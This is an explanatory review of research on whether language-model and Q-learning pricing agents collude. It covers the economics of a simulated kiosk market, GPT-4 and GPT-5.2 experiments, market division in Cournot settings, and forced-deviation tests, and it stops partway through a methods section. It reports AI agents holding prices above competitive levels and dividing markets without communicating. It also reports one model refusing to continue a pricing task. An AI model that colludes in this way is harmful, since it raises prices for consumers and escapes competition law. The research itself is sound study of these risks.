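# Can Language Models That Set Prices Collude? Routes and Evidence

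## What collusion means and how a simulated market measures it

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend a firm's prices. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used it for decades, and online marketplaces brought it to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. A pricing agent is a program that sets a firm's price each period. Some firms now build these agents on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and respond in writing to written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters of generative AI pricing tools.

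Competition authorities worry that such agents, each told only to maximize its own firm's profit, might hold prices above the competitive level. How serious this concern is depends partly on what counts as collusion, which economists and lawyers define differently.

### Three routes to one price

Two kiosks on a beach sell bottled water that costs them $1 a bottle. If they compete, both end up charging about $1.47. This is the competitive price, or Nash price, at which neither can increase its profit by changing only its own price. If one person owned both kiosks, she would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit. Both figures come from the model market worked through below. Any price above $1.47 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

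The owners could meet and agree on $1.92. This would be explicit collusion, in which firms, or agents acting for them, agree on prices or market shares by communicating. Software may then implement what they agreed. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

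Suppose instead that the owners never speak. One kiosk raises its price to $1.92 and waits. The owner of the other has noticed that whenever it cuts its price, the first kiosk cuts too and both earn less, so the owner raises the price to match and leaves it there. This is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by reacting to each other, without any agreement. The CMA distinguishes two ways in which software might produce it. A firm may install a program that predictably follows price rises and punishes cuts, or a more advanced system whose only goal is to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without anyone having intended it.

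Finally, both kiosks might subscribe to the same pricing service, send it their sales figures and take its advice to charge $1.92, without ever dealing with each other. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the pricing service as the hub. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024), in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, argue that prices align most fully when the hub treats its clients as a group. Its software then calculates what all the kiosks would earn by charging more, rather than what one would earn by discounting.

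Claimants under section 1 of the US Sherman Act must prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court has called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful" (quoted in Ezrachi and Stucke). A swimmer who pays $1.92 may therefore have a claim if the owners agreed on the price, but not if they only watched each other's price boards, even though she loses the same amount in both cases.

Economists define tacit collusion more or less strictly. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who counts firms as colluding only if their strategies reward a rival for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting. This excludes high prices that result from failing to find the best price. Fish and colleagues use a looser definition, in which algorithmic collusion is any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price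 Competition* (2024) also uses the phrase for outcomes alone, but warns against conflating high algorithmic prices with collusion in the narrower sense. A paper that reports "algorithmic collusion" may therefore have shown that prices were high without showing that the algorithms rewarded and punished rivals.

### What a language-model agent sees and does

In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, a program sends the language model a new prompt at the start of each period, asking it to set a price. The prompt tells the model to maximise the firm's long-run profit and gives the cost of a unit and a price ceiling, set well above the monopoly price to discourage absurd bids. It also includes a record of up to 100 past periods, with the firm's own sales and earnings and the prices every firm charged. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the prompt also contains the notes it wrote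 for itself in the previous period.

The model returns text containing its reasoning, new plans and insights for the next period's call, and a price. The program reads the price, calculates how much each firm sells, adds the results to the record and repeats the process, for 300 periods in all. Nobody gives the agent the demand formula or tells it whether its competitor is a person or a machine, and the sellers communicate only through their prices. An agent could use this record to notice a rival's price cut and respond to it, which is the minimum that tacit collusion requires.

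### A market small enough to solve

Most of these experiments use one small market, which Calvano and colleagues set up for an older type of pricing program and Fish and colleagues took over. Each customer on the beach buys from kiosk 1, buys from kiosk 2, or buys nothing. The share of customers who go to kiosk 1 follows the logit formula, a standard way of turning the appeal of several options into the share that each attracts:

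q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how much customers care about the difference between the sellers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes, and a seller who undercuts the other even slightly takes every customer. The first seller's profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁, where c is the cost of a unit. The usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. With these values, the first term becomes exp(8 − 4p₁) and the last becomes 1.

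At the competitive price, each firm is charging the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. This implies a margin of p − c = μ/(1 − q). The margin rises with the firm's share, q, because a firm with more customers gains more by charging them extra and losing a few. If both firms charge 1.473, each firm's term in the demand formula is exp(2.108), or about 8.23, and its share is 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1) = 0.471. The formula then gives a margin of 0.25/0.529 = 0.473, which matches the margin at that price. Neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223 per potential customer.

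A single owner of both kiosks follows a different rule, p − c = μ/(1 − q₁ − q₂), because she loses only the customers who stop buying water, not those who switch kiosks. Her best price is about 1.925, at which each kiosk serves 0.365 of the customers and earns 0.337. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the same two prices.

If one kiosk cheats while the other stays at the monopoly price, the cheater's most profitable price is about 1.66. At that price it wins 62.2% of the customers and earns a profit of 0.412, while its rival gets 21.7%.

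| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of customers | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| One undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

With a thousand people on the beach, the kiosk that cheats makes $412 that day instead of $337, and the kiosk that kept to the agreement makes $201, less than it would have made under open competition. Fish and colleagues multiply the quantities by 100 and, in some runs, the prices by 3.2 or 10. This scaling leaves the economics unchanged, and they use it so that the language model receives plausible sales figures and the result does not depend on one currency scale.

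### How patient a firm must be

If the kiosks competed only once, the monopoly price would not hold, because a kiosk would earn 0.412 by undercutting its rival and only 0.337 by keeping to the monopoly price. Repeated competition changes this because the rival can respond the next day. The simplest response is what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both kiosks charge the monopoly price until one undercuts the other, then charge the competitive price forever.

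Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. A firm that keeps the price up earns 0.337 in every period, which is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in each period afterwards, worth 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

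δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

The fraction uses unrounded profits. Its numerator is what a firm gains today by cheating, and its denominator is the difference between its profit on the day it cheats and its profit on a day of punishment. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for this market at about 40 percent. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both firms charge the competitive price, neither can earn more by changing its price alone.

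This condition is easy to meet. A firm would have to value tomorrow's dollar at less than 39 cents before it preferred to cheat, and the usual simulation sets δ at 0.95. Even a much milder punishment would be enough to deter cheating. If the rival charged the competitive price for a single period and then returned to the collusive price, a cheating firm would gain 0.074 today and lose 0.115 tomorrow, so any δ above about 0.65 would sustain collusion. Fast software makes cheating even less attractive because it shortens the period. Ezrachi and Stucke imagine the petrol stations of Martha's Vineyard, a Massachusetts island. Before such software, an employee presumably had to drive around to read rivals' prices, so a discount might have gone unmatched for a while, whereas a program can match it before it attracts any extra customers.

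So impatience rarely stops two firms from colluding in this market. The hard part is reaching a high price without talking, and having a response to cheating that the other firm has reason to expect.

### The price index

Researchers report results on a scale that runs from the competitive price to the monopoly price:

price index = (p − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473)

The price index is 0 when firms compete fully and 1 when they price as a single owner would. It is negative if their average price is below the competitive level and exceeds 1 if it is above the single-owner level. An average price of 1.70 gives an index of 0.50. The profit index is calculated the same way, with a profit of 0.223 scored as 0 and a profit of 0.337 scored as 1.

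The same market can score higher on the profit index than on the price index, because profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.70, the price index is about 0.5 and the profit index about 0.71. If both charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 and the profit index about 0.87. So a paper that reports 67 percent on the price index and another that reports 85 percent on the profit index may be describing much the same market.

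Neither index contains any information about why a price is high.

### The programs that learned to charge more

The modern debate began with Q-learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each action, and every cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action in that situation. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues the situation was the pair of prices from the period before, and the program could choose among 15 prices. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each period the program updates one cell, the one it has just used:

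new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α, set at 0.15 in their main experiment, determines how much weight the program gives its latest experience. At first the program picks prices at random to explore. It then picks the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs play each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods in a row, and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, and still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

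What made the paper famous was the attempt to show that these prices were collusive in Harrington's sense. Calvano and colleagues took away the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish anything, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When δ fell to 0.35 the profit index dropped to 0.16, at most a few points above what rounding to a 15-price menu can produce by itself. (It crept up again at still lower values, which they put down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

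Then they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, an early form of the forced-deviation test. The rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period, and in most cases both prices returned to their starting levels after five to seven periods. The forced cut left the firm that made it worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that Q-learning programs also reach collusive prices when firms take turns setting prices, provided they have only a few prices to choose from. With more prices available, the programs increasingly produced price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

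### Why few firms would have used them

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Learning is slow partly because the programs update one cell at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds another cause: a program cannot punish anyone while it is still choosing prices at random, so its rivals cannot learn to collude with it, and the long period of exploration contributes nothing to collusion. The paper also reports that more advanced algorithms learn collusive prices much faster, though only in a subset of runs.

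A firm that first trained its program in a simulation would still have to retrain it at real prices with real customers. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs mostly learn to coordinate with one particular partner. When they paired programs from different sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. With retraining, it recovered to somewhat below 0.85 in less than a tenth of the original training time.

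In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's goal. Competitors would also have to commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same time and give it the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule one might try outperforms it. They argue that firms that managed all this would probably have needed a cartel agreement first. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

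Fish and colleagues tested language models because these practical objections to Q-learning do not apply to them. Language models are already trained and can work in many environments.

### Strategy or by-product

The other objection does carry over, because it concerns what can be inferred from a high price. Q-learning programs can end up with high prices because they have learned badly. Suppose a program has no memory and maximizes only today's profit. Early on, it tries 1.66 while its rival is charging 1.70, and earns 0.313. Later, both programs are charging 1.92 and earning 0.337 each. Cutting to 1.66 would now earn 0.412, but the program's table still lists the old profit of 0.313 for that price, so once exploration has died away, it never tries 1.66 again. The price stays high because this error is never corrected, without any punishment or threat.

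Several groups have found versions of this. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary of the literature, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that short-sighted programs fall back to competitive prices if they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Abada and Lambin attributed high prices to too little exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza traced them to errors that two programs make at the same time because they are learning from each other. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls collusion that arises without memory "spurious". *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning programs hold a high price without punishment, and others under which they behave like a grim trigger.

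Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the charge, and their programs with memory did react to price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recently made the sharpest attack on that evidence. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reproduced the original pattern. The average price index was 0.668, the rival dropped its price after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of them. They then froze the programs and tried other disturbances. When they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the two tables together led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so prices would have returned after any shock.

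A reaction to price rises does not rule out punishment, since a strict enough rule may punish any departure, including upward ones. The profit calculation is a more serious objection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan against each frozen partner, and it earned on average 17.5 percent more than the program did. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions each program was playing a best response to the other, but in the newer study this held for only one pair out of 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only whether a single departure is profitable if the program then returns to its old strategy. That reading seems right, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which results from holding the program's later behaviour fixed. A firm that kept adjusting after its first cut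 would have found the extra profit, but the programs had stopped searching.

The importance of this result depends on the competitor. Two Q-learning programs that have both stopped exploring will not try to exploit each other, so their customers overpay whether or not the high prices are enforced. A rival that plans ahead would take the 17.5 percent gain. However, most pairs in the study trained for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, and the gain shrank to 10.4 percent in the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule. Even so, the result means that a forced price cut followed by a price war and a recovery is weaker evidence of enforcement than it looked in 2020. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusion to table-based Q-learning in this one market, and leave open whether more complex learning agents acquire a real punishment rule.

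## High prices without any message between agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's criticism applies to programs that learned by trial and error and then stopped searching. A language model instead starts from written instructions and can respond to anything in its record of past prices, so any high prices it reaches need a separate explanation. The main evidence that language models do reach high prices comes from Fish and colleagues, who ran their central experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. The August 2026 version of their paper adds later checks, including one on the much newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

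### A seller with no rival

An agent that cannot find the most profitable price as a monopolist might overcharge by mistake when it has a rival. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested five models as monopolists, with three runs each. GPT-4 settled close to the monopoly price in all three runs, and in 96 percent of the periods after the hundredth it earned 99 percent of the maximum possible profit. The other four models never settled near that price. Llama 2 failed to produce answers in the required format, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once explaining that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

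In a further set of monopoly runs, GPT-4 found the right price in all 12 runs when it could carry notes from one period to the next, but in only 6 of 12 when the program wiped its notes after every period.

### Two prompts, two price levels

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents the same prompt and put them in the kiosk market. As described earlier, each run lasted 300 periods, and the agents could communicate only by setting prices. The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt's opening paragraph and ran the market 21 times with each, seven times at each of the three currency scales. The results are averages over the last 50 periods.

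Both prompts tell the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. Prompt P1 repeats the point about profit, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". Prompt P2 allows risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

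Agents with either prompt charged more than the competitive price. The average price with P2 was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Prices with P1 were substantially higher, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). P1 pairs also earned more in total than P2 pairs, and came close to what a single owner of both firms would have earned.

The P2 pairs earned 28.6 per firm and period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so their profit index was 0.55. Two firms that both held their price at 1.689 would have earned about 30.1 each. The shortfall means that prices differed between runs or between the two firms, or kept moving, which one would not expect from a smoothly working cartel. Some P1 pairs even priced above the monopoly level, where charging more reduces both firms' profits. A perfect cartel would have no reason to do this, so at least some of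 the high pricing under P1 must be misjudgment.

The gap between the prompts must arise because their wording changed what the agents did with knowledge they already had. Only P2 tells the agent that low prices sell more, but P1 agents knew this too. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents, with no market history, whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more product, and P1 and P2 agents both answered yes 20 times out of 20.

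This result is a problem for honest merchants, because P1 reads like an ordinary business instruction. Asking the model first would not have helped either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said that it would not and that collusion was illegal and unethical.

The paper also prints the record one agent saw after nine periods, in a run with a slightly different opening instruction. In the first period the two sellers charged 1.50 and 3.75. From the sixth to the ninth, the agent charged 2.15, 1.95, 1.85 and 1.80, and its rival charged 2.00, 1.90, 1.85 and 1.80. Each of the agent's four prices was 5 or 10 cents below the last price it had seen from its rival, although its notes recommended staying 25 to 50 cents below. The sellers reached these prices by starting high and slowly undercutting each other, though the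 price index of 0.72 after nine periods would look like collusion on its own.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the agents wrote for themselves. They split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". They found one of these phrases in 239 sentences, about one in 370. P1 agents wrote 59.8 percent of these, although they wrote slightly less than half of all the sentences.

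An agent that mentions a price war may want to avoid one or may be planning to start one. To tell which, Fish and colleagues compared each sentence with two sets of phrases, one with phrases such as "Avoid a price war" and the other with phrases such as "Start a price war". They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the avoidance phrases.

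The agents that charged more also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. This is only a correlation. The prompt could have produced both the words and the prices, and a language model's written reasoning may not be what determines its answer. Avoiding price wars was also a rare topic in what the agents wrote.

Fish and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They returned a finished run to an earlier period and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence from another run, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war" (the original also mentions eroding profits). They also emptied the agent's file of insights, in case it contradicted the new plan. Then they let the agent set its next price and compared it with the price it had set the first time. This method, which they call implantation, gave 3,024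 comparisons from three sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and twelve starting points (periods 2 to 13).

Prices were 0.039 higher on average after the implant, which Fish and colleagues put at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. This is a rise of about 0.09 on the price index. The effect was larger in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them. Another possible explanation is that P1 agents were already charging more and had less room to raise prices.

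Fish and colleagues then looked for other themes by sorting all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The theme most overrepresented in P2 agents' writing, compared with P1 agents', was undercutting the competitor, while the most overrepresented in P1 agents' writing was keeping prices within a range that had been profitable. They implanted four sentences about undercutting in the same way, and across 4,032 comparisons prices fell by 0.038. This time the effect was larger in P1 runs (0.050) than in P2 runs (0.025).

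| Implanted plan | Comparisons | Average change in price | In P1 runs | In P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

These experiments show that what an agent writes in its notes affects what it charges. The insights file was emptied in both, which might have moved prices by itself, but that cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The 0.077 gap between the two must come from the content of the plans.

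The further inference that the agents fear retaliation is weaker. All three price-war sentences combine a worry with an instruction to avoid either drastic drops or constant undercutting. An agent that followed the instruction would charge more even if it didn't know what a price war was. Separating the two effects would require an implant that tells the agent to keep its price up without giving a reason.

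The timing and size of the effect also limit how much it can explain. The implants changed a single price somewhere between periods 2 and 13, while the high prices come from periods 251 to 300. P2 agents ended up pricing 0.216 above the competitive price, more than five times the average effect of the implant. Worry about price wars probably contributes to this gap, as Fish and colleagues claim, but on these numbers most of it remains unexplained.

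### Whether the sellers follow each other's prices

Their other line of evidence ignores the text and uses only the prices. If agents punish price cuts, a low price from one firm should lead to a low price from the other in the next period. Fish and colleagues fitted this equation to periods 101 to 300:

price now = a + b × own last price + c × rival's last price + error

Here a is a constant for each firm in each run, b measures how slowly a firm changes its own price, and c measures how strongly it follows its rival's price.

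| | Both agents use P1 | Both agents use P2 |
|---|---|---|
| b (own last price) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| c (rival's last price) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower under P1 and about a fifth of a cent lower under P2. The P2 estimate is statistically weak (about 0.02, with a standard error of 0.013). Because b is positive, the response fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper and longer-lasting under P1, the prompt with the higher prices.

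This response would be mild in the kiosk market. Suppose both kiosks charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single day. If the other responds as the P1 estimates predict, it lowers its price by less than 3 cents the next day, then closes about half of the remaining gap each day. The kiosk that cheated gains 0.074 at once and loses only about 0.024 over the following days, even with the usual high weight on future profits, so a response of this size would not deter cheating. The estimates could still miss a strong reaction to rare, deep cuts, because they are averages and the equation assumes that the response is proportional to the cut.

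A more basic difficulty is that the regression can show that prices moved together but not that any agent was defending a high price. In this market, an agent's best reply to a cheaper rival is to lower its own price somewhat, even if it has no intention of punishing the rival. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.21 for an agent whose goal covered only the current period. Two prices that drift down together over a run, like those in the nine-period record, can also produce a positive c.

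### Noise, unequal products and impatience

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment under several other conditions between January and March 2024. In one of them, the appeal of buying nothing varied at random from period to period, so the same prices could bring different profits in different periods. The prompt included a warning about this. Over 21 runs per prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level, and P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents (p < 0.001).

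The noise was small, moving a seller's sales by about 1 percent at the competitive price and about 5 percent at the monopoly price. Noise is dangerous for real cartels because a firm with poor sales cannot tell whether demand fell or a rival has been giving secret discounts. Here, the agents did not face that problem because each one saw every price.

In another variation, one firm sold a better product, with a quality value of 2.75 instead of the usual 2. Both firms again charged and earned more than they would have under competition, and the firm with the better product charged more. P1 agents still charged more than P2 agents at each quality level, but with 12 runs per prompt the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Prices also stayed above the competitive level when a P1 agent faced a P2 agent.

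Calvano and colleagues' programs had largely stopped colluding when the discount factor fell to 0.35. A language model has no discount factor to lower, so Fish and colleagues tested impatience in March and April 2025 by writing it into the prompt. They replaced P2's instruction about long-run profit with a goal under which "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original P2, and the average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6.

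A perfectly rational agent would have cut its price if it became impatient enough, but the prompt does not specify how impatient to be. A firm that values tomorrow's dollar at 90 cents would also prefer its profit sooner, yet it would still find collusion worthwhile because the threshold in this market is about 39 cents. The unchanged price is therefore equally consistent with a patient, strategic agent and with one that never considers future punishment.

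Unexpectedly, agents told to prefer early profit were 1.7 times as likely as ordinary P2 agents to mention price wars in a given plan, nearly always as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

### GPT-5.2 and other models

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and most of the results above are data from 2023 and 2024. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the P1 market 21 more times with GPT-5.2, set to "high" reasoning effort, which gives the model more room to work through a problem before it answers. They report averages and medians over the last 50 periods:

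| | Average | Median | Competitive level | Monopoly level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Profit per firm | 27.19 | 29.19 | 22.29 | 33.75 |

Fish and colleagues describe the newer model's average price and profit as about halfway between competition and monopoly. The model earned less than GPT-4, which came close to monopoly profits with the same prompt. Its average price gives a price index of 0.70, but its average profit gives a profit index of only 0.43. If prices were equal and steady, the profit index would be higher than the price index, so some runs probably had excessive or very unequal prices, which raised the average price and lowered the average profit.

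Tran and Yu's smaller set of GPT-5.2 runs, with the same prompt but fewer periods, supports this. Of eight sessions, two reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one ended with the two firms at different prices, two settled at low prices, and two ended with prices still falling. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, not significantly above it. These outcomes vary too much to be summarized as "GPT-5.2 colludes."

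Fish and colleagues mention that in follow-up work they also found supracompetitive pricing, to varying degrees, in several of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. However, the same experimental design can produce different price levels. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under P1 than under P2, but the P2 average fell below the competitive price.

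Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents built like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high in self-play, where every seller is a copy of the same agent, even when products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer. When the agents instead received summaries of their own past profits and issued a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. A firm might well choose the second arrangement to save on model calls rather than because of competition law.

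### Low bids in auctions

Bidders can keep prices down, much as sellers can keep them up. In March 2024 Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents in a repeated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Two agents competed for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. After each round, each agent learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. Google adopted the same kind of feedback for its advertising auctions.

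Under competition, both agents bid v and earn nothing, because each can beat any lower bid from the other by bidding slightly more. If they colluded perfectly, both would bid almost nothing, and each would win half the time and earn 0.5v per round on average.

Again there were two prompts. A1 included a reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", and A2 a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Over 12 runs with each prompt, A1 agents earned 0.115v on average and A2 agents 0.006v. The A1 pairs therefore earned just under a quarter of what perfect collusion would have brought them. For an item worth a dollar, the auctioneer took in about 77 cents from A1 bidders and nearly 99 cents from A2 bidders.

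Cheating is more tempting here than in the kiosk market. If both agents bid the same amount, one of them can raise its bid by a cent, win every round and almost double its profit, whereas a kiosk that undercuts the monopoly price gains only about 22 percent. If cheating would bring a permanent return to competition, a bidder must value a dollar earned in the next round at 50 cents or more today to resist, compared with 39 cents for a kiosk. This could explain why the bidders ended up closer to competition than the sellers did, or the bidders may have been following the hint in their prompt. Fish and colleagues report bids and profits for the auctions, but no test of how a bidder responds when the other raises its bid.

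### Dividing up the products

Firms can also avoid competing by leaving each other's markets alone. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this in a market where firms choose quantities and the price follows from total supply, as with oil or coal. (Economists call this Cournot competition; *Institutional AI* (2026) later took the same market as its replication target.) Two firms could each make two products, A and B. For both products the price was

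price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

In the main version, one firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents had the same kind of notes as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. They also received the last 15 rounds of their own quantities, profits and market shares, along with the market prices. Each run lasted 50 rounds, a number the agents did not know. Lin and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most research in this area does something similar.

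They measured division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms it is 0.5 if they split a product equally and 1 if one firm sells all of it. They measured harm by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, as a fraction of its value under competition. The demand formula and the costs give the two reference points in this table:

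| | Total units of each product | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | Consumer surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Each firm alone in its cheaper product | 60 | $70 | $1,800 | 1 | 0.67 |

In the run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents each withdrew completely from one product (an HHI of 1 for both products), and buyers lost most of what they could lose if the two acted as one firm (a consumer surplus ratio of 0.726). The agents also divided the market in a run where the costs were $49 and $50, so a large cost advantage was not necessary. GPT-4.1's results differed significantly from competition at all three levels of randomness tested, with five runs per level for each of two sets of costs. Many of the six models divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

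Lin and colleagues think the agents understood that returning to a product they had abandoned would bring retaliation, because they stayed out even though returning would have been profitable in the short run. The gain would have been small. If the other firm makes 60 units of its product, an intruder does best by adding 20, which lowers the price from $70 to $60. The intruder gains $200 a round, and the other firm loses $600. If the other firm retaliated by entering the intruder's market and the two went back to full competition, each would earn $1,444 a round instead of $1,800. A firm that values a dollar in the next round at 36 cents or more today would do better to stay out.

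But staying out has simpler explanations. According to the prompt, making none of a product "may be justified if this yields more profit, especially when marginal costs are high", which is close to recommending that the agent drop the product it makes at higher cost. An agent may also leave because both firms have flooded the market and it is losing money, and then never check whether conditions have improved. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote in its notes that exit made sense when total supply kept the price of B below cost. Another, however, wrote about watching for the competitor's return or for "sudden retaliation" in the other product, which is closer to the reasoning that Lin and colleagues suspect.

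The agents did not always plan to maintain this division, either. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that had specialized completely in B noted that its competitor was now making less of A and concluded that going back into A looked profitable. Lin and colleagues count this as competitive behavior. Testing whether retaliation kept the other agents in separate products would require forcing an agent back into the product it had left and seeing how its rival responded.

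## Whether the high prices are enforced by punishment

Forcing an agent to cheat and watching how its rival responds would also settle much of the argument about pricing agents. In October 2026, Tran and Yu published the results of this experiment on nine language models in the kiosk market. The models had only written instructions and no extra training in pricing.

Tran and Yu call a high price collusive only if a seller who undercuts it is punished. At $1.92, either kiosk owner could earn more that day by undercutting the other. If she doesn't, she may expect the other kiosk to retaliate, or she may not have noticed the opportunity. Swimmers see $1.92 on both price boards in either case. But the threat of retaliation keeps a cartel's price stable because undercutting fails, whereas a price that stays high through oversight lasts only until one owner notices she could earn more.

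### Copying the market and forcing a cut

Tran and Yu let two agents play a full session and then copy the whole market, including the price record, each agent's notes and the random numbers still to come. In the copy, they replace one agent's price for a single period, usually with one 10 percent lower. In a second version, they use whatever price would earn the agent the most that period. The agent still writes its own notes. Both markets then run for about six more periods, and Tran and Yu compare the rival's prices in the two.

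Both markets use the same random numbers because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. With these numbers shared, the agents should behave identically until the cut changes what they see. In trial runs without a cut, models on the researchers' own machines gave the same answer in both markets in 94 to 98 percent of calls. The figure was 23 to 45 percent for OpenAI's service, which follows such settings only loosely. The average difference between the markets was still close to zero, so the mismatch adds noise to the results but does not bias them.

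The response is the fall in the rival's price divided by the size of the cut. Suppose both kiosks charge $1.81 and the experimenters force one of them down to $1.63 in the copy. If the other charges $1.63 the next day in the copy but still $1.81 in the original, its response is 1. If it charges the same price in both, its response is 0.

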